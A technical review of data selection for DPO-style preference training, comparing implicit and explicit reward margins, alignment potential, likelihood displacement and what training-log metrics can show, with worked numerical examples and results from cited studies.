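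Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, starting with the easiest pairs. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral 7B model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The unadjusted win rates rose even more, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. In a separate comparison, shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit comes from leaving out the difficult ones.

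Their explanation is that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. For Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep was 64% at 3 billion parameters, 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. Wrong labels alone would not explain the increase, because all three models trained on the same labels. These shares are approximate, because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, with a reward model as the judge.

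Gao and colleagues also tested whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of a small, curated dataset. This did not prevent the drop in performance. The test can rule out that most of these labels were wrong, but a large minority could still have been, because if 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. In another test, they reversed the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores. This improved DPO's length-controlled win rate by less than one point, though the gain may be small partly because of the reward model's errors.

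Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that the difficult pairs include both correctly labeled pairs that may be too hard for the model and mislabeled ones. One pair of medium difficulty asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen answer is right and the rejected one is wrong, so the pair is informative, but perhaps not to a model that cannot do the addition. One of the most difficult pairs asks the model to punctuate a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response adds the punctuation, while the chosen one goes on to describe fjords and glaciers. Gao and colleagues describe this label as incorrect.

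Leaving out difficult pairs can also weaken a model's skills. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Mistral model scored 14.5% after Selective DPO and 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute part of this gap to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

Qi and colleagues tested Selective DPO, and its length-controlled win rates were no better than random selection's on any dataset. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half and found that keeping too few easy pairs works less well. A fairer test would use the same scoring model to compare both ends of the ranking, with several different shares of the pairs kept.

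Deng and colleagues found that policies trained on a tenth of UltraFeedback, selected for large implicit and explicit margins, scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than policies trained on the full dataset. They argue that random errors are more likely to flip the label when the true margin is small. Because they selected for both margins, their result does not isolate the effect of the implicit margin.

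### Removing ambiguous pairs

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) introduces Reward Margin Optimization, which removes far fewer pairs. The method's margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, with no reference model and no adjustment for length. In the earlier example, this margin is −130 − (−88) = −42 before training and −118 − (−84) = −34 afterwards.

The filter first trains a model on the whole dataset, then removes every pair whose margin was negative before training and fell further. The example pair stays because its margin rose by 8. Multiplying this rise by β gives the pair's DPO implicit margin, 0.8. So the filter removes a pair if its implicit margin is negative and the base model already found the chosen response less likely than the rejected one. These pairs are suspicious because training on their own labels should have raised their margins,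 so the rest of the data must have lowered them.

The filter then removes most of the remaining pairs whose margin after training is close to zero. The printed formula would keep these pairs, but the text and the share removed show that it was meant to remove them. Without a reference model, much of this margin reflects length. In the example, the −42 comes mostly from the chosen response's 20 extra tokens. Two responses that are similar in length and equally predictable can therefore have a margin near zero, even if one is clearly better.

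Ru and colleagues tested the filter on 8,000 dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Removing 6% of the pairs raised the length-controlled win rate over the untrained model by about 2 to 4 points. The method also arranges training batches so that each contains a wide range of margins. With batches arranged this way, the filter added at most 1.6 points. The standard error of the unadjusted win rates was about 1.75 points, so the filter's separate contribution is uncertain. On one model, removing about 10% of the pairs gave the largest benefit.

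### Informative pair, tie or wrong label

A margin near zero is weak evidence of a wrong label. If implicit margins were as well calibrated as the reward model's in the earlier example, a pair with a margin of 0 would be no more likely to be mislabelled than the average pair, while a pair with a strongly negative margin would be much more likely to be. Real implicit margins are probably less reliable, but strongly negative ones should still be the stronger sign of an error. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the labels noticeably less often when the selection rule favoured pairs that a reward model and the policy ranked in opposite directions by wide margins. The results of Yang and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues may therefore be compatible, since pairs with near-zero margins can be useful even if those with strongly negative margins are often harmful.

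A tie is harder to distinguish from a preference that the policy has not yet learned, because both give an implicit margin near zero. A reward model can help, since a large explicit margin makes a tie less likely, and alignment potential builds on this. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), training on pairs with small explicit margins produced poor policies, whereas Yang and colleagues got good results from pairs with small implicit margins. These results are compatible if the two kinds of margin are as weakly correlated as Deng and colleagues found. The size of the explicit margin may not always matter much, though. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum difference in ratings from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%.

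Training larger models on the same pairs would also help distinguish pairs that were too difficult from ties and wrong labels. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that difficult pairs become useful as model capacity grows, which should not happen with ties or wrong labels.

The most direct test would be to have several people relabel pairs from each part of the margin range. They would split on ties, disagree with the recorded label where it is wrong, and agree with it where the policy still has something to learn. The studies by Yang, Qi, Gao, Ru and their colleagues relied on existing labels or on other models. The experiment on MultiPref by Cho and colleagues comes closest to this test, but the differences were small.

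Without such labels, a developer can keep the uncertain pairs but give them less influence. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) does this by lowering the target margin for pairs whose current margin is small. This limits the damage from ties and wrong labels, but it also weakens the signal from pairs the policy could have learned from.

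## How reliable the implicit reward is as a judge of responses

A developer who has trained a policy with DPO can score new responses with the policy's implicit reward instead of training a separate reward model. This is only worth doing if the implicit reward ranks responses about as well as a separate model would. Several experiments have compared the two on the same preference pairs.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

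Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO policies trained from the same three language models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of runs on the held-out pairs, so neither had an advantage, but it was more accurate in over 90% of runs on the other datasets. Across five settings in which the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

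Both scores predict people's choices on unfamiliar data rather poorly. When Gemma-2B is trained on one dataset and tested on a different one of the four (out of six) with human labels, accuracy averages 59% for the implicit reward and 61% for the explicit one. Either score reaches 71–78% on held-out pairs from its own training set, so changing the dataset affects accuracy more than changing the kind of score. The exact gap between the scores is uncertain. For Gemma-2B over all the unfamiliar datasets, it is 3.7 points according to the averages that Lin and colleagues report, but 2.1 points when calculated from their results for the individual datasets.

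For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 combinations. In two of those, it was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and tested on other chat data. After training on those votes, it also scored higher on RewardBench, 60.1% to 56.3%.

A difference of a few points in accuracy can compound when a policy repeatedly trains on its own responses. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of this training with Gemma-2B, using either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward to choose the best and worst of eight responses. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

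Zhou and Li's more recent test of style preferences included the implicit reward of a Tulu 3 model trained with DPO, which ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, little better than guessing. A Skywork reward model built on the same Llama 3.1 8B family reached 68.0%. The two models had different training data, so the difference in how they compute the score may explain only part of the gap.

### Sensitivity to wording

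Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to what each score is computed from. An explicit reward model turns its internal state after reading the response, a vector h, into a number. If only this last step is trainable, one training step on a preference pair changes the score of a new response in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

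The score rises if the new response's internal state aligns more closely with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. These states largely reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response should rise too, even if the two share no words.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and these compete with each other. Suppose a policy answers a question with one word and gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, "Sure" 40% and "No" 5%. It then trains on a pair in which "Yes" is chosen and "No" is rejected. If only the last layer changes, a small training step changes the log-probability of each word in proportion to

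(1 if the word is chosen, −1 if it is rejected, 0 otherwise) − (0.50 − 0.05).

The implicit reward changes by +0.55 for "Yes", −1.45 for "No" and −0.45 for "Sure", even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes". An unused word such as "Never" also falls by 0.45, so the policy has learned nothing about whether "Sure" is better than "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token responses and fixed internal states, the implicit reward's accuracy on words absent from the training pairs stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank the same words correctly if its internal states separate agreement from disagreement.

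With longer responses, training can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response and raise that of a paraphrase of the rejected one, even reversing their ranking. This happens particularly where the differing words are likely substitutes for each other. To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small language models to prefer agreement. Implicit rewards and explicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time. This is an extreme case, because the training data contained only eight different responses.

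They then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real datasets. For one test, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
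| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The clearest evidence that the implicit reward is sensitive to wording comes from the second maths test, where its accuracy fell to the level of guessing and the explicit reward's did not. The UltraFeedback results are less clear because the explicit reward model was more accurate on the reworded pairs, but its accuracy fell more after rewording, by 8.7 points compared with 4.4 for the implicit reward.

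After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was almost 10 points better than the explicit reward model on maths and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. A developer who needs to score responses from a new field therefore cannot assume that an explicit reward model will do better, and would need to test both. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found almost no gap on average, while Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. The two papers used different models and training settings, so the gap probably depends on these too.

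### Checking without generating

Another explanation for the gap is that the implicit reward is harder to learn. Training it to score a good answer highly also makes the policy more likely to write that answer, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

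Pythia-1B was trained on pairs in which the chosen response was a correct route and the rejected one was not. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. But the policy that defines the implicit reward generated no correct routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

A policy can judge answers accurately without being able to generate them, because its implicit reward measures only how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ without making correct answers more than exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer, the policy's chance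 could still be as low as one in 45 million. The difficulty of generating answers therefore cannot alone explain why implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit reward models, though it may still affect how well DPO policies write.

### When the margin grows and the chosen response becomes less likely

The same property makes a growing margin a poor sign of better output. With β = 0.1, suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 40. The implicit margin is then

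0.1 × (−10 − (−40)) = 3,

which corresponds to a 95% probability that the chosen response is better. But the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response than it was before training. Raising the chosen response's log-probability by 20 and lowering the rejected one's by 10 would give the same margin and the same loss. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, DPO does not directly constrain the likelihood of either response or control which other texts gain probability.

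In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability during successful training. It is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In their simplest experiments, they trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as little as 3%, but the probability of harmless variants such as "yes" rose. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability increased most.

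This happens because of how the model represents the words. If it represents "Never" as a more emphatic "No", the direction from "Never" to "No" also points towards "Yes". Suppose the vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.2, 0.5) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". Training moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one, here (0.2, −0.5). The dot products of this direction with the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are −0.2, −0.49 and +0.2, so "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

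A similar failure occurred with whole responses. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more using DPO. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and for over 70% of prompts both were refusals, so training often made one refusal less likely in favour of a similar one. Refusal rates fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

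"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" introduces a similarity score, CHES, to find the pairs that make chosen responses less likely during training. The score is computed from the model's internal states for the two responses. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always produced larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability, while the lowest-scoring subsets produced a rise. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals that occurred with the full set. These results complicate selecting pairs with small implicit reward margins, because the two responses in such a pair may be very similar.

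Displacement is common, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found it on held-out pairs. It is partly to be expected, because the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, is the negative of a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO must therefore make chosen responses less likely. This follows only if the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, which is roughly true when developers first train that model to imitate them. If the reference model wrote both responses, the chosen one's log-probability could rise by 10 while the rejected one's fell by 20, and the average would still be negative.

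A drop in a chosen response's likelihood during training can correct an overestimate by the implicit reward. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step lowers a response's likelihood when the response wins fewer comparisons than the policy's implicit reward predicts. For example, if the policy predicts that a response will win 90% of its comparisons but it wins only 70%, its likelihood falls even though it is usually the chosen one.

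Some developers add a loss term that keeps the chosen response likely. This term also prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering by similarity raised the refusal rate more. But it does not guarantee good output. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with such a term on preference pairs about financial filings and tested it on three tasks. The chosen responses' average reward stayed almost flat, and over 96% of the margin came from making rejected responses less likely. Accuracy at extracting details from a filing hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points.

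Performance fell most on the sorting task, perhaps because it required only a label, whereas most of the chosen responses in training were long analyses. Most of the damage occurred while the margin was between 1 and 3, well before it reached its final value of about 7. Yuan tested one model and did not repeat the training without the extra term, so the cause of the damage is still unclear.

### Why DPO policies often rank pairs wrongly

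In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined the policy's own probabilities instead of its implicit reward. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy is at least as likely to write the chosen response as the rejected one. It was below 60% on common datasets for most of the preference-trained models they tested. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for example, reached 54% with length adjustment and 42% without it.

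The reference model largely determines these rankings. Suppose it gives the rejected response a log-probability 30 higher than the chosen one, and β is 0.1. To rank the chosen response higher, the policy needs an implicit reward margin above 3, which lowers the DPO loss on that pair from 0.69 to below 0.05. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH-RLHF data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the held-out loss was lowest.

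They also calculated how accurate perfectly trained policies would be, and the typical result for Zephyr was 98–99%. This standard is probably too optimistic, because the calculation treats unanimous labels as evidence of an extremely large latent margin.

The implicit reward can be right even when ranking accuracy is low. If the latent margin in the example is 2, the best possible policy raises the chosen response's relative log-probability by 2 / 0.1 = 20. The rejected response is still ahead by 10, but the implicit margin is exactly 2. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods' objectives differ in such cases, because DPO rewards an improvement over the reference model even if the policy still favours the rejected response. However, the implicit and latent margins are equal whichever response the policy favours, and the policy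 in this example is also the optimum for RLHF. Their result is a stronger warning about the policy's output than about the implicit reward, since a policy can satisfy the DPO loss and still be more likely to write the worse response.

### What the curves in training logs can support

Training libraries log these quantities during a run. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, the average for the rejected responses, the average difference between the two (the margin), and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward (the accuracy). This accuracy is the rate at which the implicit reward agrees with the labels, which is different from the ranking accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured.

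Rising accuracy on the training pairs shows only that the policy is fitting the labels. Accuracy on held-out pairs is more useful because it estimates how well the implicit reward predicts new labels of the same kind. If people supplied those labels, held-out accuracy is evidence of how well the implicit reward predicts human choices on similar prompts and responses. Held-out pairs from the same dataset often share its phrasing, so claims about other data should be tested on pairs from another source or pairs with reworded responses.

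The size of the margin is harder to interpret because it depends on β, any adjustment for length and numerical precision. Yuan's margin of 7 came from a model stored in a compressed four-bit format during training. With the uncompressed base model and more precise arithmetic, the margin was about 3. Libraries may also scale the margin differently. In a sample log from the company Thinking Machines, the average rewards are 0.0536 and 0.0322, a difference of 0.0214, but the logged margin is 0.0021. The loss in the same log, 0.684, is too low for an average margin of 0.0021, so the logged margin seems to be ten times too small. Margins are therefore safest to compare within one run or between runs with identical settings.

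Tracking the chosen and rejected rewards separately gives more information than tracking only the margin between them. *ACPO* (2026) reports a DPO run on a model that handles images and text in which the chosen reward rose at first and later sank to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. The paper's own method gave about +10 and −20. The margins, 27 and 30, are similar, but the DPO policy had lost much of its early gain on the chosen responses. A chosen reward below zero means that these responses have become less likely than under the reference model, which is a good reason to inspect the output. The 30-point loss in Yuan's experiment shows that a steady chosen reward is not enough to rule out problems.

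These curves all describe texts already in the dataset, so developers also need to sample new responses during training. Chen and colleagues did this with Pythia 2.8B and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while the ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs kept improving. A developer who picked the final checkpoint for its held-out loss would have missed an earlier one with a higher win rate.

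## Combining explicit and implicit margins in one metric

A preference pair can look valuable by its explicit margin but useless by its implicit margin. Huang and colleagues found such a pair in a public dataset labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. The prompt asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The chosen response answers false and explains why, and the rejected response is just "1". The pair's explicit margin is 6.9 and its absolute implicit margin is 6.3, so a rule that keeps pairs with large explicit margins would select it, while a rule that keeps pairs with small implicit margins would drop it.

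The rules also give different results for a pair in which a user proposes a sentence game and both responses cheerfully accept. Its margins are 0.7 and 0.8, so only the implicit rule would select it.

Alignment potential is the absolute explicit margin minus the absolute implicit margin. The Tabasco pair scores 0.6 and the game pair −0.1, both below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that the policy has little left to learn from either pair.

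### From the ideal gap to alignment potential

The derivation starts from the equality of the implicit and latent margins at the optimum. Before a policy gets there, the distance between the two shows how far it still has to go on a pair:

ideal gap = | latent margin − implicit margin |.

If the latent margin is 3 and the implicit margin is 1, the ideal gap is 2. Since r* is unobservable, Huang and colleagues replace the latent margin with a reward model's explicit margin.

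They also remove the outer absolute value. If the target is 2 and the implicit margin is already 5, the ideal gap is 3, but DPO only ever pushes the margin upwards, so training on the pair would make the gap larger. The signed gap,

explicit margin − implicit margin,

is −3 for this pair and puts it near the bottom of the ranking.

The signed gap is largest when the reward model and the policy strongly disagree, which can happen because the reward model is wrong. The mislabelled pair that Huang and colleagues show has this problem. The prompt gives a summary of the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and requires "No answer" if the summary does not say. It does not say, but ArmoRM scored "Impis" above the response that pointed this out. The explicit margin is 6.2 and the implicit margin is −5.5, so the signed gap is

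6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7,

nearly seven times the dataset's average. A selection by signed gap would take this pair early. Huang and colleagues therefore use the absolute value of each margin, which gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, and the pair falls below the average.

### When the reward model and the policy disagree

In these datasets the reward model chose the labels, so every explicit margin is positive. The signed gap and alignment potential are therefore identical unless the implicit margin is negative, meaning the policy contradicts the label. Taking absolute values changes the result only for those pairs, by twice the size of the implicit margin, a difference of 11 in the *Zulu Dawn* example.

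The drawback of this decision is that the metric can give the same score to a pair that would change the policy a great deal and one that would hardly change it. Suppose the summary had mentioned impis, so that the label was right and the policy confidently wrong. With the same two margins, the pair would still score 0.7, and selection by alignment potential would probably leave it out, although it could correct a serious mistake. A pair on which the policy already favoured the chosen response by 5.5 would also score 0.7, yet DPO's update factor σ(−m) is 0.996 at a margin of −5.5 and 0.004 at +5.5.

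Whether it helps to rank a pair low when the reward model and the policy disagree depends on which of them is right more often. Suppose the reward model identifies the better response in 75% of pairs and the policy in 65%, with independent errors. They disagree on 42.5% of pairs, and the reward model is right in 62% of those disagreements. Ranking all of these pairs low would hold back more correct labels than wrong ones.

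If both margins were well calibrated and their errors independent, the log-odds that the label is right would be the sum of the signed margins. For the *Zulu Dawn* pair, that sum is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, which gives a probability of 67%. So alignment potential measures confidence in the label when the policy contradicts it, and how much room the policy has to improve when the policy agrees with it. Ranking all pairs by alignment potential mixes these two quantities. For example, a pair with an explicit margin of 4 and an implicit margin of −1 scores 3, the same as a pair with margins of 4 and 1, but its label is less likely to be right (95% against 99%) and the difference between its signed margins is larger (5 against 3).

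The policy's implicit margin in the example is also limited evidence. It comes from SimPO's length-normalised log-probability, because DPO's implicit margins are zero before training. "Impis" scored −8.9 and the full sentence −3.4. A single rare word is hard to predict, while an ordinary sentence contains many easy tokens, so the sentence might have scored higher even if the summary had named the soldiers. In the Tabasco pair, the bare "1" also scored lower (−7.7) than the answer with an explanation (−1.4).

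Huang and colleagues support the use of absolute values with the GPT-4 check mentioned earlier. They sampled 1,000 pairs from the top 10% by signed gap and the top 10% by alignment potential. In both the Gemma and the Llama dataset, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often on the pairs selected by alignment potential. This is reasonable evidence that pairs with a large signed gap are more likely to be mislabeled, although GPT-4 is itself a proxy for human preferences.

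The check does not compare alignment potential with the explicit margin alone. That simpler rule might do as well, because it does not penalise pairs when the policy agrees with the label. The training experiments also leave out the signed gap, so they do not measure whether avoiding wrong labels is worth the loss of correctly labelled pairs that the policy ranks backwards.

### How much weight the implicit margin gets

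The implicit margin contains the constant β, and changing β can reorder the pairs. Suppose pair A has an explicit margin of 4 and an implicit margin of 0.5 before multiplication by β, while pair B has 2 and 0. Their scores are

A: 4 − 0.5β, and B: 2.

At β = 1, A is ahead by 3.5 to 2. At β = 4 they are equal, and at β = 6, B is ahead by 2 to 1. As β approaches zero, pairs with large explicit margins rank highest, and as β grows, pairs with small implicit margins do. By choosing β, the user decides how much weight to give each of these two conflicting rules.

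Different reward models also use different units. In practice, Huang and colleagues divide each absolute margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiply the implicit part by a weight α:

score = |explicit margin| / s_r − α × |implicit margin| / s_π.

They considered five values of α, from 0.25 to 5. They used 1 for a Llama dataset labelled by the reward model PairRM, 2.5 for the two datasets labelled by ArmoRM, 2.5 and 5 in the main experiments with self-generated data, and 0.5 in an experiment on dataset size. They list the need to tune α as a limitation. Tuning also complicates the comparison with the single-margin rules, which have no such parameter. If they chose α using benchmark results, alignment potential had several attempts at a good score, while the other rules had one.

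The rescaling also weakens the link to the derivation, because the gap between two margins is a distance from the optimum only if both are in the same units. Dividing log-probabilities by length weakens it further, because the Z(x) term no longer cancels when the two responses differ in length. The practical score is easier to justify as a trade-off that favours pairs that the reward model separates clearly and whose responses are about equally predictable per token. The *Zulu Dawn* score depends on the same choice of units, since Huang and colleagues rescaled the explicit rewards in their examples to a range comparable with the implicit ones. Doubling the weight on the implicit margin changes that score from 0.7 to −4.8, and halving the weight changes it to 3.45.

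### Results on existing and self-generated data

The first experiments used the datasets published with SimPO, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Gemma-2-9B-it had written the responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Huang and colleagues selected 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, either at random or by highest explicit margin, implicit margin or alignment potential. They then trained each model on the selected pairs with SimPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts on which a judge model compares answers.

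Alignment potential gave the best results for both models. It beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. It also came first when Huang and colleagues used the Llama dataset labelled by PairRM, and when they trained Gemma with DPO instead of SimPO. The advantage therefore does not depend on ArmoRM or on SimPO's loss, though in every case the explicit margins came from the same reward model that labelled the pairs.

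The experiments with self-generated data used an adapted version of eva, a framework in which a language model rewrites existing prompts to produce new ones. The model being trained answered each prompt five times, and the responses ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became a pair. Every model trained on pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts plus 10,000 additional pairs. The additional pairs came either from 10,000 more UltraFeedback prompts or from the rewritten prompts, selected by explicit margin (eva's own rule) or by alignment potential. Each cell gives the Arena-Hard win rate, followed by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

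| Model and training method | More UltraFeedback prompts | Selected by explicit margin | Selected by alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 35.0 / 42.7 | 31.4 / 40.0 | 35.4 / 42.8 |
| Gemma, DPO | 56.4 / 62.6 | 56.0 / 63.3 | 56.6 / 63.9 |
| Llama, SimPO | 28.5 / 35.8 | 32.6 / 41.1 | 34.6 / 43.8 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 53.5 / 66.4 | 61.0 / 66.8 | 60.9 / 66.9 |

Alignment potential beat the explicit margin in seven of the eight comparisons. Its lead was 2 to 4 points for Llama but at most 0.6 for Gemma, which is too small to distinguish from chance. With DPO, adding more UltraFeedback prompts did almost as well as selecting rewritten ones. For Llama, alignment potential's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 3.3 points higher than with those extra prompts, but its length-controlled rate was only 0.15 points higher, so most of the gain probably came from longer answers.

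Huang and colleagues also tried eva's original order, which selects before rewriting. Selecting by alignment potential still gave a higher length-controlled win rate than selecting by the explicit margin in all four settings. In three of them, however, using more UltraFeedback prompts worked better than either.

Gemma trained on 30,000 selected pairs beat Gemma trained on the full UltraFeedback set of about 60,000 by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 3.4 on Arena-Hard. The selected pairs included rewritten prompts, so the gain may come partly from the new prompts. Training on a random 30,000 pairs from the same pool would have separated the effect of selection from that of the new prompts. In another experiment, Llama kept improving over three rounds of generating, selecting and training, and stayed ahead of versions trained on UltraFeedback prompts alone. For these runs, Huang and colleagues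 tuned a training parameter and reported the results that were best on Arena-Hard, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Huang and colleagues also prove that choosing the pair with the largest gap at each step takes fewer than half as many training steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof applies to the ideal gap, which is computed with the true reward, and to a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt.

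The argument is easiest to follow with a single prompt. The error of a response is its implicit reward minus its true reward. Adding the same constant to every error does not matter, so training is complete when all the errors are equal. The ideal gap of a pair is the difference between the errors of its two responses. With the best learning rate, a training step on a pair replaces both errors with their average.

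Suppose four responses have errors of 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the sum of the squared errors is 20. The first and last responses have the largest gap. Training on that pair brings both errors to 0 and reduces the sum to 2. Training on a random pair, which in the proof can be a response paired with itself, reduces the sum to 15 on average. With n responses, training on a random pair removes 1/n of the squared error on average, while training on the pair with the largest gap always removes at least 2/n. In simulations with ten responses, random selection needed about six times as many steps as selecting the largest gap.

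The theorem does not carry over to the practical metric. If an imperfect reward model replaces r*, the largest gaps will include the cases where it is most wrong, and training on them moves the policy away from what people want. A language model also shares its parameters across responses, so a training step on one pair changes the errors of many others, as with "Yes" and "Sure" in the experiments on implicit rewards. And the theorem assumes a new choice of pairs after every step, based on the current policy, while Huang and colleagues chose their 40% once, before training.

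The sampler in the theorem's proof also prefers pairs that alignment potential scores low. If the true margin is 6.2 and the policy's is −5.5, the ideal gap is 11.7, and the sampler would pick this pair ahead of almost any other, but alignment potential gives it only 0.7. The proof is about speed with perfect rewards, so it cannot justify a correction that Huang and colleagues introduced because rewards are imperfect.

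### Selecting for two large margins

Deng and colleagues also combine the two margins, but they treat a large implicit margin as a point in a pair's favour. Their method, BeeS, turns each signed margin m into a number between 0 and 1:

p = (m − L) / (U − L),

where they first clip m to the range from L to U. L is −2 and U depends on the data. They then combine the two numbers as if they were independent probabilities that the label is right:

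P = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ).

Suppose U is 6 for both margins and the explicit margin is 4, so p₁ is 0.75. If the implicit margin is also 4, P is 0.90. If the implicit margin is 0, p₂ is 0.25 and P falls to 0.50. Alignment potential, with equal weights, ranks these pairs in the opposite order, scoring the first 0 and the second 4. Because p is only 0.25 at a margin of 0, a near-tie counts as evidence against the label in BeeS, so P is better read as a selection score than as a probability.

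Deng and colleagues tested the explicit and implicit margins separately. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table gives percentage win rates against reference answers.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
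| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

The pairs with the most negative implicit margins were very harmful on all three datasets, which supports ranking confident contradictions low. This support is indirect because Deng and colleagues selected the pairs regardless of their explicit margins. If a reward model strongly favours the chosen response, the label is more likely to be right than the average label in this group.

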